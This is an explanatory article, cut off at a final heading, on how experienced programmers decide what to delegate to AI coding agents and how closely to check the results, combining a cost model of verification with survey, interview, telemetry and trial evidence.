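# How skilled users divide work between AI delegation and their own checking

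## The choices a user makes, and how they are studied

People who use AI systems at work hand over some pieces of each job, keep others, and decide how closely to check the results. Delegation means handing over a piece of work, whether or not a check follows. Checking, or verification, is any effort to find out whether the result is correct, from a glance to a line-by-line reading. Much of the evidence on these decisions comes from programmers. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) places software development at the forefront of this kind of delegation, followed by writing, research, data analysis and design.

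In an ordinary programming task, a programmer might have to add a button that deletes a customer record from a company's web application. The programmer has a coding agent, an AI system that plans and carries out programming tasks by editing files and running commands. Widely used coding agents include Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Codex. The job involves planning, writing, testing, reviewing and releasing, and the programmer faces the same four choices at every step.

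| Step | Delegate unchecked | Delegate and spot-check | Delegate and fully review | Do it by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Let the agent decide what "delete" means | Read the plan only for who may delete | Read and correct the whole plan | Write the plan |
| Writing | Accept the changed files unopened | Read only the lines that touch the database | Read every changed line | Type the code |
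| Testing | Accept the agent's report that its tests pass | Click the button on a few dummy records | Read every test and run them all | Write and run the tests |
| Reviewing | Accept a second agent's verdict on the code | Look into one or two points it raises | Compare its whole report with the code | Read the change without AI help |
| Releasing | Let the agent put the new version online | Glance at the error log afterwards | Read every command before it runs, and its result | Run the commands |

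A programmer can spot-check a part or sample of the AI's work, or do a full review before accepting any of it. A programmer who dislikes what the check turns up can give the agent new instructions or redo the work, which means discarding it or rewriting it by hand.

The steps depend on one another. If the programmer never says whether a deleted record should be recoverable, the agent has to decide. If it chooses permanent deletion, all its tests may still pass, because they only confirm that the record is gone. Park and colleagues observed one developer whose work included adding a delete feature. The developer described looking during review for "the gap between my intent and the result", and explained that a written plan never holds the whole intent, so the agent guesses the rest.

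Programmers allow AI more independence in some steps of their work than in others. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents how much independence they allow, on a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). The share answering 4 or 5 was 53% for testing and 34% for planning. In *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, reports that 67% of developers who work with AI use it to write code in areas they know and 61% to find and fix faults, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Ease of checking seems to matter a good deal in these choices. In the same survey, which drew 30,903 responses in all, 48% said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, which was the most common answer, and only 7% said they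 trust it for many tasks including important decisions.

The agent also asks for decisions while it works. It does this through permission prompts, which request the user's approval before an action such as running a command that alters the customer database. Many tools offer auto-approval, a setting that lets the agent act without asking each time. Permission prompts need separate attention from the code because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a command can delete data and a file read can expose passwords without leaving any trace in the finished code.

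The catch rate, the share of AI errors that a person's check finds, measures how good each of these checks is. If the agent's change contains ten errors and the programmer finds seven, the catch rate is 70%. The programmer can't calculate this rate without knowing how many errors they missed, but a researcher who planted the ten errors can.

Users miss some errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when evidence at hand shows it is wrong. For example, an agent reports that all tests passed, and the programmer accepts the report even though the log on the same screen lists a failure. If the log had shown no failure, accepting the report might still have been a mistake, but it would not have been automation bias. Both kinds of miss matter for scalable oversight, which covers methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge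 unaided.

### Who counts as a skilled user

Park and colleagues limited their study to people with at least three years of professional software development, or of graduate-level research in a software-heavy field, who regularly used coding agents for substantial work on real projects. They reasoned that such people know enough to judge an agent's output critically and have used agents long enough to have settled habits. Accepting a change after ten seconds is a decision when the user could have written the code, but an observer learns little when a beginner accepts one, because the beginner may have had no grounds to reject it. The same test applies to a doctor reading a scan or a lawyer checking a brief.

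These criteria measure exposure, which is an imperfect stand-in for ability, so meeting them doesn't guarantee a high catch rate. Other researchers use less strict criteria. Wu and colleagues required only that respondents be adults who currently use coding agents, and the largest group had three to five years of programming experience. Half used agents daily, but the median respondent had used them for only 12 months. A user's "settled habit" may therefore be about a year old, and it may have formed on a weaker model than the one they use now.

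### Supervising machines before AI

Engineers faced this division of labour long before language models existed. Thomas Sheridan, working from cases such as aircraft autopilots and industrial robots, described the human as a supervisor. In Park and colleagues' summary of his account, the supervisor moves through five stages. In *Plan*, they work out what the process and the machine can do and set the goals, limits and strategy. In *Teach*, they turn the plan into instructions the machine can execute. In *Monitor*, they watch whether the work goes as intended, and in *Intervene*, they revise the instructions or take more direct control. In *Learn*, they reflect on what happened to inform the next plan. The stages form a short loop from intervening back to teaching, whenever the instructions need changing, and a long loop through learning to the next plan, once the work is satisfactory. The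 programmer with the delete button follows a very similar process, except that the written plan often serves as the instruction, so planning and the first round of teaching merge. Park and colleagues rework the five stages into seven because a coding agent decides much of how to do the work, whereas Sheridan's machines mostly followed goals or instructions that people had spelled out.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), drawing on industrial process control and aircraft cockpits, that automation leaves people the hardest checks while removing the practice they need for them. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate, and the operator is left with the rest, chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than normal operation because something has already gone wrong, but an operator who has only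 been watching loses manual skill and working knowledge through lack of use. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that people can maintain effective visual attention to a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour. And if the plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The most successful systems, which seldom need human intervention, may therefore require the most spending on training. Not all of this applies equally to software. A programmer can reread a code change, run it and return to it the next day, while an operator has to respond to a chemical process as it happens. The half-hour limit is more relevant to watching an agent work than to reading what it has written. But the difficulty of judging a system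 that is better than its judge applies fully to software.

### What each kind of study can show

Researchers have used five main methods to study whether skilled users fall into Bainbridge's trap, and each method leaves something unmeasured.

Observation shows what users do and in what order. Park and colleagues watched 19 developers over video calls as each spent about 40 minutes on a task from their own projects and thought aloud. Such sessions show a developer reading the agent's running commentary for a while, turning to other work, then coming back and stopping the agent because something looks wrong. Few people would report this so exactly from memory. But 40 minutes is a small part of a software project, and people may check more carefully when a researcher is watching. After the task, the participants drew diagrams of how they supervise, but the researchers had first shown them Sheridan's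 five stages, which may have influenced the drawings. The study was not designed to measure whether this supervision caught errors.

Interviews reveal users' reasons better than observation does. In interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, summarised by Wu and colleagues, developers said that unfamiliar agent-written code is hard to review and that they sometimes take passing tests as evidence that it is correct. An observer would have seen only a programmer running tests and moving on. But people in interviews explain their habits after the fact, and they tend to recall them as tidier than they were.

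Surveys cover many people in little depth, and they supply the usual figures on how many programmers use agents. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) polled 1,100 developers and other working professionals in late April 2026 and found that 59% used AI agents at work, up from 31% in the site's 2025 survey. Daily use rose from 14% to 37%. Most respondents (63%) rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

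The comparison is rough. The 2025 survey was far larger, with more than 49,000 developers according to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). The share of people who use no AI also rose between the two, from 14% to 21%, which is odd during an AI boom and suggests that the smaller poll reached a different mix of people. Neither group was a random sample. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents to the annual survey choose to take part, that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list, and that the wording of the general question on AI use changed in 2026.

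Later surveys found higher use. In Stack Overflow's October 2026 survey, 66% of AI users used coding agents. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of professional developers used them at work at least weekly between May and July, and 68% used them daily. JetBrains sells such tools, but it surveyed more than 15,000 people and weighted the answers by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with its own products. It counted only people who program as part of their job, whereas the April poll also included executives, students and academic researchers. Agent use has clearly grown fast and was normal among working programmers by the middle of 2026, though the exact share depends on who is surveyed.

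Surveys of habits have other problems. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203 after removing incomplete, duplicate, careless and suspicious ones, including five from respondents that identified themselves as bots or language models. The remaining responses are self-reports from a single point in time, so the survey could show that respondents who allow their agents more independence also approve actions with less scrutiny, but not that either habit causes the other.

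Usage records, or telemetry, are a product's logs of what its users and agents do. They don't depend on users' memories, and they cover far more people than interviews could. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, analysed millions of sessions and found that experienced users turn on auto-approval more often and also interrupt the agent more often. But the records don't show why users acted. A careful approval and a reflexive one look the same in the log, except perhaps for the time taken, and the log seldom shows whether the work was right. The company that owns the records also decides which ones outsiders can see.

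Only randomised trials give firm evidence about causes. Researchers assign AI use at random, by person or by task, so that a difference in results comes from the AI and not from the sort of person who likes using it. Trials can also show how unreliable self-reports are. In a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR, which Wu and colleagues cite, experienced open-source developers believed AI tools had made them faster, but they took 19% longer. That figure applies to the tools of early 2025 and doesn't show how agents affect programmers' speed now. The more lasting lesson is that people's beliefs about their work can differ from what is measured, so every survey answer about time saved or care taken deserves some suspicion.

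Experiments are also the most direct way to measure a catch rate, because the researcher can plant errors and count how many of them participants find. But experiments are less realistic than ordinary work, because participants usually do short tasks in code they do not own and may guess that there are errors to find.

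## When a check is worth its cost

A programmer who can catch 70% of an agent's errors may still be right not to check its work. Checking takes time, much of the work needs no correction, and some errors are less trouble to tolerate than to find. The small model below makes this trade-off exact for the button that deletes a customer record. It measures both effort and harm in minutes of work, using illustrative values.

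| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H | Doing the task by hand | 60 minutes |
| s | Specifying the task for the agent | 5 minutes |
| c | Checking the result | 20 minutes |
| p | Chance that the result contains an error | 0.2 |
| d | Catch rate | 0.7 |
| r | Repairing an error that the check finds | 15 minutes |
| L | Loss from an error that the user misses | 240 minutes |

If we assume for now that the programmer makes no mistakes, writing the code by hand takes H, or 60 minutes. Unchecked delegation takes s + pL on average. The programmer spends five minutes writing instructions and has a one-in-five chance of losing four hours recovering deleted records, so the average is 5 + 0.2 × 240 = 53 minutes.

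Checked delegation takes an average of s + c + p[dr + (1 − d)L] minutes. The programmer always spends s on the instructions and c on the check. If there is an error, they either find it, with probability d, and spend r on the repair, or miss it and lose L. The average here is 5 + 20 + 0.2 × (0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 240) = 41.5 minutes, the lowest of the three.

Subtracting the expected time with a check from the expected time without one gives pd(L − r) − c, so a check is worthwhile when pd(L − r) is greater than c. Here pd is the chance that the check finds a problem, and L − r is the time the programmer saves by finding it early. In this example, the check saves 0.14 × 225 = 31.5 minutes on average and takes 20. H doesn't affect whether to check, but it does affect whether to delegate at all.

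When L is close to r, a check saves almost nothing, however good the checker is. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) does a lot of prototyping and is "okay with letting the agent just run wild" when doing it. The same interviews suggest that r is easy to underestimate. An agent fixing one fault may change other parts of the code, so developers feel they have to reread all of it. If every repair requires a second 20-minute check, r is 35 minutes, and the first check saves 28.7 minutes instead of 31.5.

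Assuming that manual work is flawless understates its expected time. If work done by hand has a probability q of containing an error, its expected time is H + qL, not H. The difference matters most when L is large. When L is 600 minutes, checked delegation takes an expected 63.1 minutes, so a programmer who never makes errors should write the code by hand in 60. But a personal error rate of just over 0.5% makes checked delegation faster, and at 5% the expected time for manual work is 90 minutes. A fallible programmer may also make an error in the repair, which reduces the saving from a caught error from L − r to (1 − q)L − r.

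### How a better AI can let more damage through

The programmer should stop checking if a new model makes fewer errors and p falls from 0.2 to 0.12. The same is true if p stays at 0.2 but the programmer's catch rate falls to 0.4, perhaps because the skill has faded.

| | Unchecked | Checked | Cheaper choice | Loss from missed errors under that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 53 | 41.5 | Check | 14.4 |
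| p falls to 0.12 | 33.8 | 34.9 | Don't check | 28.8 |
| d falls to 0.4 | 53 | 55 | Don't check | 48 |

With the better model, the programmer's expected total time falls from 41.5 minutes to 33.8. Yet the expected loss from missed errors doubles from 14.4 minutes to 28.8, because the AI makes 40% fewer errors but the programmer no longer checks for them. The increase is sudden. At p = 0.13, a check is still barely worthwhile and the expected loss from missed errors is 9.4 minutes, but at p = 0.12 it is 28.8. The AI's error rate would have to fall to 6% before the loss returned to 14.4 minutes.

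Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) prove a more general version of this result in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model the worker also chooses how hard to check, and each extra bit of effort finds fewer errors than the last. The best choice is still manual work, unchecked delegation or checked delegation, and a tiny difference in ability can move a worker from one to another. A more capable AI can therefore lower the quality of work from people who are poor at checking, even though they choose rationally. How abruptly workers switch depends partly on the model's assumptions. When Huang and colleagues added a penalty that rises with the degree of delegation, partial delegation appeared as a middle option and the switch became smoother, but the loss of quality remained.

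*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that falling error rates justify stopping human review altogether. It puts reviewing at 10–15% of developers' working hours in large organisations and argues that this time stays constant while AI reviewers leave fewer and fewer defects for a human to find. It concludes that human review has already stopped being worthwhile. The reasoning has the right form, because as p falls with c fixed, a crossover must come for any given L. But the crossover comes much later for a payment system than for an internal dashboard, so no single date can hold for all software.

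### When someone else bears the loss

A programmer can skip a worthwhile check without carelessness or automation bias if they count only their own share of L. Say a support team does half the work of recovering deleted records, so a missed error takes 120 minutes of the programmer's time and 120 of the support team's. The programmer's expected time is then 29 minutes without a check and 34.3 with one. Skipping the check saves the programmer 5.3 minutes but adds 16.8 to the support team's expected loss. With the starting values, checking stops saving the programmer time once their share drops below about two-thirds of the loss.

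Huang and colleagues base their analysis on the same split between a worker and an institution. To show how their model could use real data, they take one clinician's records on 38 patient cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible conditions in 17 cases. With the AI's output, the clinician did so in 15 cases, and the average time per case fell by about a third. A difference of two cases proves nothing about doctors in general, but the pattern is worrying because the patient is the one harmed if a clinician makes more mistakes to save time.

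The work of checking can also fall to someone else. In many software teams a colleague must approve a change before it joins the shared code, so a programmer who submits agent output without reading it leaves the reading to that colleague. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The extra reviewing may come from poorer code, from less checking by the programmers who submit it, or both. Self-reported time savings tend to miss this extra work. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, note that the hours JetBrains employees said they saved leave out time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material.

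An employer can correct the split by rewarding checks. In the support-team example, any reward worth more than 5.3 minutes to the programmer would restore the check and save the support team 16.8 minutes. Huang and colleagues find that such rewards lead a wider range of workers to check, provided the employer can observe their effort. That condition is hard to meet in code review, where a reviewer who reads the code presses the same button as one who skims it.

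### Spot-checks

A light check can be better than either a full review or no check. Suppose a five-minute look at the lines that touch the database catches 40% of errors. At the starting values, the total is 40 minutes, slightly less than the 41.5 for a full review, though the loss from missed errors is twice as large, at 28.8 minutes. At p = 0.12, where a full review is no longer worthwhile, the five-minute look lowers the total to 28 minutes. Spot-checks make sense whenever the most conspicuous errors turn up in the first few minutes and the rest take slow work to find, such as recalculating a result or asking a specialist.

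A user can also check a few tasks fully and leave the rest unchecked. If errors occur independently, the chance of finding at least one in n checked tasks is 1 − (1 − pd)^n, where p is the AI's error rate and d is the chance that a check catches an error. If the AI gets one task in a hundred wrong and a check catches 70% of errors, checking 50 tasks has about a 30% chance of finding an error. At 20 minutes per check, that takes almost 17 hours. A 95% chance would require 427 checks, or more than 140 hours.

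Such checks aren't worth doing just to prevent losses. Each takes 20 minutes and saves about 1.6, so L would have to be about 48 hours for them to break even. They are more useful for testing the AI. If p were really 0.2, ten checks would find at least one error 78% of the time. Spot-checks can expose a bad system quickly, but they are little help in distinguishing a good system from a very good one.

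They have another weakness. However many tasks are checked, the user observes only the product pd, the AI's error rate times the share of errors the user catches. A user who finds errors in 5% of checked tasks might be catching half the errors of an AI that errs 10% of the time, or a tenth of the errors of an AI that errs half the time. Unchecked delegation to the second AI would produce five times as many errors. Errors also tend to cluster in unfamiliar or awkward tasks, so a random sample may contain none of the tasks that matter. A user who knows where the AI tends to fail can do better by choosing what to check.

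### Whether people respond to the cost of checking

People seem to weigh something like pd(L − r) before accepting a change, though hardly anyone calculates it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people managed unaided in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could spot the error.

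Participants who saw no path accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Showing the path made no clear difference in those mazes. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced the acceptance of wrong answers because following a line was still easy when solving the maze had become laborious. Paths that were easier to follow helped more than written directions ("left, up, right"), and larger payments for correct answers also made people accept fewer wrong ones. People therefore checked more when checking took less effort (a lower c in the cost model) or when more was at stake. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a strategic choice rather than a fixed flaw of human thinking. Solving mazes for pay is very different from professional work, so the experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

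Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make a related argument about AI explanations, which many researchers had hoped would help people reject bad advice. They argue that an explanation helps a person decide only as far as it makes the answer easy to verify. A path through a maze does this, but highlighted phrases in a film review don't, because the AI can point to real praise in the opening lines and still miss that the reviewer hated the film. Of the 29 experimental results they list, five involved explanations that allowed verification, and in all five, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. The same happened in three other results, but in those the AI's answers and confidence scores were enough without any explanation. Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results were known, so the pattern may look neater than it would in a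 fresh test.

A check can also work in only one direction. If the AI's route crosses a wall, the route is wrong, but the maze may still have a way out. Software tests, like those for the delete button, have the same limit.

Fok and Weld would judge reliance by the user's strategy, not by the outcome of a single case. Relying on the AI is appropriate when the user can expect it to do better than they would. By that standard, a programmer who skips the check at p = 0.12 has chosen well even if the agent then deletes the wrong records. The standard is sensible, but it depends entirely on the user's estimates.

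### What checking has cost in practice

Programmers spent a lot of their time checking even when AI tools wrote only short pieces of code. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 21 programmers using the August 2022 version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed. Each worked on a task for up to about 20 minutes, then labelled a recording of the session with what they had been doing at each point. They spent 22.4% of the time verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code. All activities involving Copilot, including waiting for suggestions and editing them, took 51.5% of the time.

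The programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion and put off checking it. They later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. The delay may not have caused the difference, since people often put off checking because a suggestion was incomplete. Because some checking happens after acceptance, a log of acceptances misses much of it. The tools in the study are now out of date, and 11 of the 21 programmers had never used Copilot before.

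Agents have changed what developers have to check. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* pointed to the amount of code and its unfamiliarity. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice, and by the second survey 82% said they spent less time writing code. Reviewing was the only one of six tasks on which respondents did not, on average, report spending less time. When Agarwal and colleagues asked JetBrains employees how AI had lost them time, 18% of the answers were about verifying its output, and for some this took longer than the AI had saved. Time is also an incomplete measure of effort, since Wu and colleagues found that many developers thought supervising agents was mentally demanding even though their workload had become lighter.

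Using AI can take more time than it saves. In METR's 2025 trial, developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 developers to list real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average, then randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to be done with or without access to AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

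The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI code, and 56% often had to make major changes to it. In the screen recordings, reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time on tasks where they could use AI. That alone can't explain the slowdown, because on a rough calculation the tasks would still have taken about 8% longer if reviewing and cleaning had taken no time. Developers also spent time writing instructions, waiting, and on attempts they later threw away. One spent at least an hour trying to get the AI to solve a problem, then reverted everything and did the work by hand.

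Under the cost model, failed attempts can erase almost all the benefit of delegation. If a user rejects 56% of results and redoes each rejected task by hand, delegation takes an average of 5 + 20 + 0.56 × 60 = 58.6 minutes, even if they catch every error, compared with 60 minutes by hand. The trial counted individual outputs, not whole tasks, so this calculation is an analogy rather than an estimate. These developers also had an unusually low H, the time to do a task by hand, because they knew the code so well. The slowdown was greater on the kinds of task they knew best. Becker and colleagues warn against reading the result as a verdict on programmers in general.

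The developers were free to ignore the AI whenever they thought it would slow them down. If they had judged well and cared only about speed, being allowed to use it should not have made them slower. Some found working with AI easier and may have accepted a delay for that reason, and several said they overused it because they were in the study. But neither reason explains why they still believed at the end that AI had made them faster.

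### Why the trial became hard to repeat

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks that AI probably did speed up such developers by early 2026 and that these estimates are too low.

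The design depended on developers being willing to work without AI, and many no longer were. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Time measurements had become unreliable too, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran.

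METR listed several possible replacements, including shorter, more intensive experiments and fixed tasks. It has since tried a fixed-task design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 users got in eight. Nobody has to give up AI in such a trial, but it compares one model with another, so it can't show how long the work would have taken without AI.

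### Misjudging the inputs

Users also lack that comparison. A programmer does each task once, with AI or without it, and never sees H for a task they delegated. The developers in the 2025 trial predicted fairly well which tasks would take long. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI, but they misjudged the difference AI made. The remaining inputs are no easier to judge, since users see only the product of p and d, and L may arrive months later or fall on another team.

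Users now report much larger time savings. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They put the increase in the value of their work lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial.

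Misjudging a single input can reverse the decision about whether to check. A programmer who believes that p is 0.12 when it is really 0.2 will skip the check and spend 53 minutes instead of the expected 33.8. One who makes the opposite mistake will check needlessly and lose 1.1 minutes. An unnecessary check can't waste more than c, which is 20 minutes here, but the time lost by wrongly skipping one grows with L and has no such limit.

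## What programmers hand over and what they keep

Programmers rarely have the figures they would need to decide whether to delegate a task, so they rely on rough rules about which tasks suit an AI. In *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) collected such rules from its own staff. It surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Its most capable models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

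The engineers delegated most readily when they could easily check the result. They also handed over self-contained parts of a project and throwaway code, such as a script for finding a single bug. They also gave Claude a lot of dull work, and respondents said that, on average, they wouldn't have enjoyed 44% of the work they did with it. Some delegated simple tasks in areas they knew little about. One engineer, who didn't know Linux or the version control system Git very well, left most infrastructure problems to Claude because they weren't difficult.

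A task also had to be long enough to be worth describing. One engineer set the minimum at about ten minutes. Another knew so much about how the team's code worked that doing a task by hand was quicker than explaining all of it to Claude.

Most of these rules fit the cost model. An easily verified result has a low c, throwaway code has a low L, and a ten-minute task has little difference between H and s. The model does not account for boredom, though, and a programmer may be willing to lose a few minutes to avoid a dull task.

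The engineers kept high-level thinking and design for themselves, along with decisions that depended on "taste" or on knowing the organisation. No test can confirm that a design is right, and the problems caused by a bad one may take months to appear. Many interviewees expected to hand over more of this work as models improved.

Few respondents thought they could leave much of their work entirely to Claude. More than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it, although on average they used Claude in 59% of their work. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered five bands, the lowest being 0–20%, so an engineer who could hand over nothing would have ticked the same box as one who could hand over a fifth. The survey also didn't define "fully", so some respondents may have taken it to mean no checking at all, and others a light check.

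Unlike most users, Anthropic's staff have early access to the company's tools and a stake in their success. They answered under their own names, and the interviewers took the first 53 people who responded. These are good reasons to doubt the percentages, but the rules are more credible because programmers elsewhere described very similar ones.

### Tasks that suited the agents of 2025

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers work with agents and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025. (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, who built the delegation model, are a different team.) All the developers had at least three years of professional experience, and the survey respondents averaged almost 13. During the observed sessions, eight developers used Claude Sonnet 4 and five used GPT-5, including some who used both.

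The survey respondents described in their own words which tasks they would and wouldn't give to an agent. The researchers counted how many called each kind of task suitable or unsuitable.

| Kind of task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Tedious or repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 |
| Standard code that every project needs | 25 | 0 |
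| Documentation | 20 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| Finding and fixing faults in general | 12 | 8 |
| High-level planning | 13 | 23 |
| Code that needs no checking or changes | 5 | 23 |
| Fitting new code into existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business rules and specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |
| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive tasks | 0 | 8 |

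These counts show how many respondents mentioned a view, not how many held it. Thirty-three people praised agents for small tasks, but most of the others may have agreed without saying so. Huang and colleagues recruited respondents from GitHub users who had shown an interest in AI projects, and only 6% of those they emailed replied. If anything, the sample should lean towards enthusiasts, which makes the lower half of the table more informative.

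The disagreement over using agents for planning is partly about what "using" means. Several respondents liked to discuss a design with an agent, or have it look for weaknesses in their ideas, but wouldn't let it settle the design alone. Respondents described agents as suitable for brainstorming 11 times and unsuitable 5 times. One observed developer asked the agent to challenge his proposal.

Developers could make a large job suitable for delegation by splitting it up. Two of the 13 had plans of more than 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at once, and the median across the group was 1.8 steps per instruction. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, developers working on production software usually delegated tasks that an agent could finish within about a minute, while prototype work sometimes ran for 20 minutes or more. But size wasn't always an obstacle.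 One of the 13 developers in Huang and colleagues' study had used agents to move a project to React, a popular toolkit for web interfaces, in three days instead of an estimated two weeks. Huang and colleagues suggest that React's popularity helped, as did the project's existing code, which the agent could build on.

Public records of agents' work offer a partial check on these accounts. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examined 9,427 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's shared code) that coding agents had produced on GitHub up to August 2025. It compared "core" developers, the fifth who had written and reviewed the most earlier changes to their project, with the rest, whom it called "peripheral". Tests and documentation made up 42.7% of core developers' accepted agent work. Peripheral developers used agents almost equally for tests, documentation,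 new features and bug fixes, at a little under 20% each, so tests and documentation together made up about 38%.

The people who knew a project best leaned towards the tasks that Huang and colleagues' respondents considered safe, but only by a few percentage points. Both groups also used agents for many new features and bug fixes. The records contain only agents' pull requests, so they can't show how much of each kind of work developers kept for themselves.

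### Reasons to keep a task

Agents had improved a great deal by the time Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 agent users in August and September 2026. They recruited 124 through social media and referrals, mostly on LinkedIn, and 79 through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Respondents lived in 25 countries, but almost two-thirds were in the United States. About a third were freelance or independent developers, who may have no colleague to review their code.

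The most common reason for working without an agent, selected by 59%, was that doing the task alone would be faster or easier, and 38% said that guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task itself. But 51% sometimes kept a task because they wanted to understand the problem deeply or practise a skill. Doing so can take longer, but it may help the programmer judge an agent's work on the same code later.

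Delegating also involves choosing which AI gets the task. Most (73%) matched the model to the difficulty of the task, and 41% used different models at different stages, for example one to plan and another to write the code. The other 27% usually accepted their tool's default model.

Of the 11 activities that Wu and colleagues asked about, respondents gave agents the most independence in testing and the least in planning. Documentation was close behind testing, with 51% of respondents rating the agent's independence 4 or 5 out of 5, and security and compliance was second lowest, at 39%. The order is much like the one in the 2025 survey, even though the models were newer. But respondents disagreed widely about each activity. In testing, 12% supervised the agent closely, and in planning, 13% let it work independently.

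### Whether the person or the task matters more

To find out how much of this variation came from the people and how much from the activities, Wu and colleagues used a statistical model that treats each rating as a sum of four parts:

rating = overall average + developer's tendency + activity's tendency + remainder

The developer's tendency is how far that person's ratings generally lie above or below the average. The activity's tendency is the same difference for one activity, such as testing, across all developers. The remainder is whatever the other parts don't predict. The model estimates how much each part contributes to the variance, a measure of how widely the ratings spread.

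Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variance in the ratings (95% confidence interval 22.7% to 32.7%), and differences between activities accounted for 2.1% (0.4% to 4.8%). A version of the model that didn't assume equal steps between the ratings gave almost the same split, 29% and 2%. The developer share is about 13 times the activity share, but variance squares differences, so in rating points developers typically differed from one another about 3.6 times as much as activities did. Knowing who gave a rating would help more in guessing it than knowing which activity it was for, but someone who knew both would still often guess wrong.

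The 2.1% is compatible with developers adjusting their supervision to the task but disagreeing about which tasks need it. Suppose one developer gives testing a 5 and planning a 1, and another gives testing a 1 and planning a 5. Both developers average 3, and so do both activities. The model would therefore assign all the variance to the remainder and none to differences between people or between activities, even though each developer supervises the two activities very differently.

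Some of the unexplained 70.3% is probably this kind of disagreement. Developers with good automated tests, for example, may be more willing than those without any to let an agent fix bugs on its own. Some of it is measurement error, since a person who hesitates between 3 and 4 might answer differently the next day. Wu and colleagues can't separate the two because each developer rated each activity only once. If they had asked the same people again a week later, stable ratings would have suggested real preferences.

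The activities are also very broad. "Testing" covers both a payment system and a colour picker, which differ in almost everything the Anthropic engineers said they considered. A survey of specific tasks, with stated stakes and a stated way of checking the result, might well show that the task matters much more. The 27.6% is also not purely a matter of behaviour, because people who supervise in the same way may choose different numbers to describe it.

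Habit could still explain a good part of the difference between people. Wu and colleagues point out that many agents let users set permissions for a whole session or project, not for each kind of work. A developer who picks a permissive setting for one task may still be using it later for a riskier one.

### What Microsoft's developers wanted to keep

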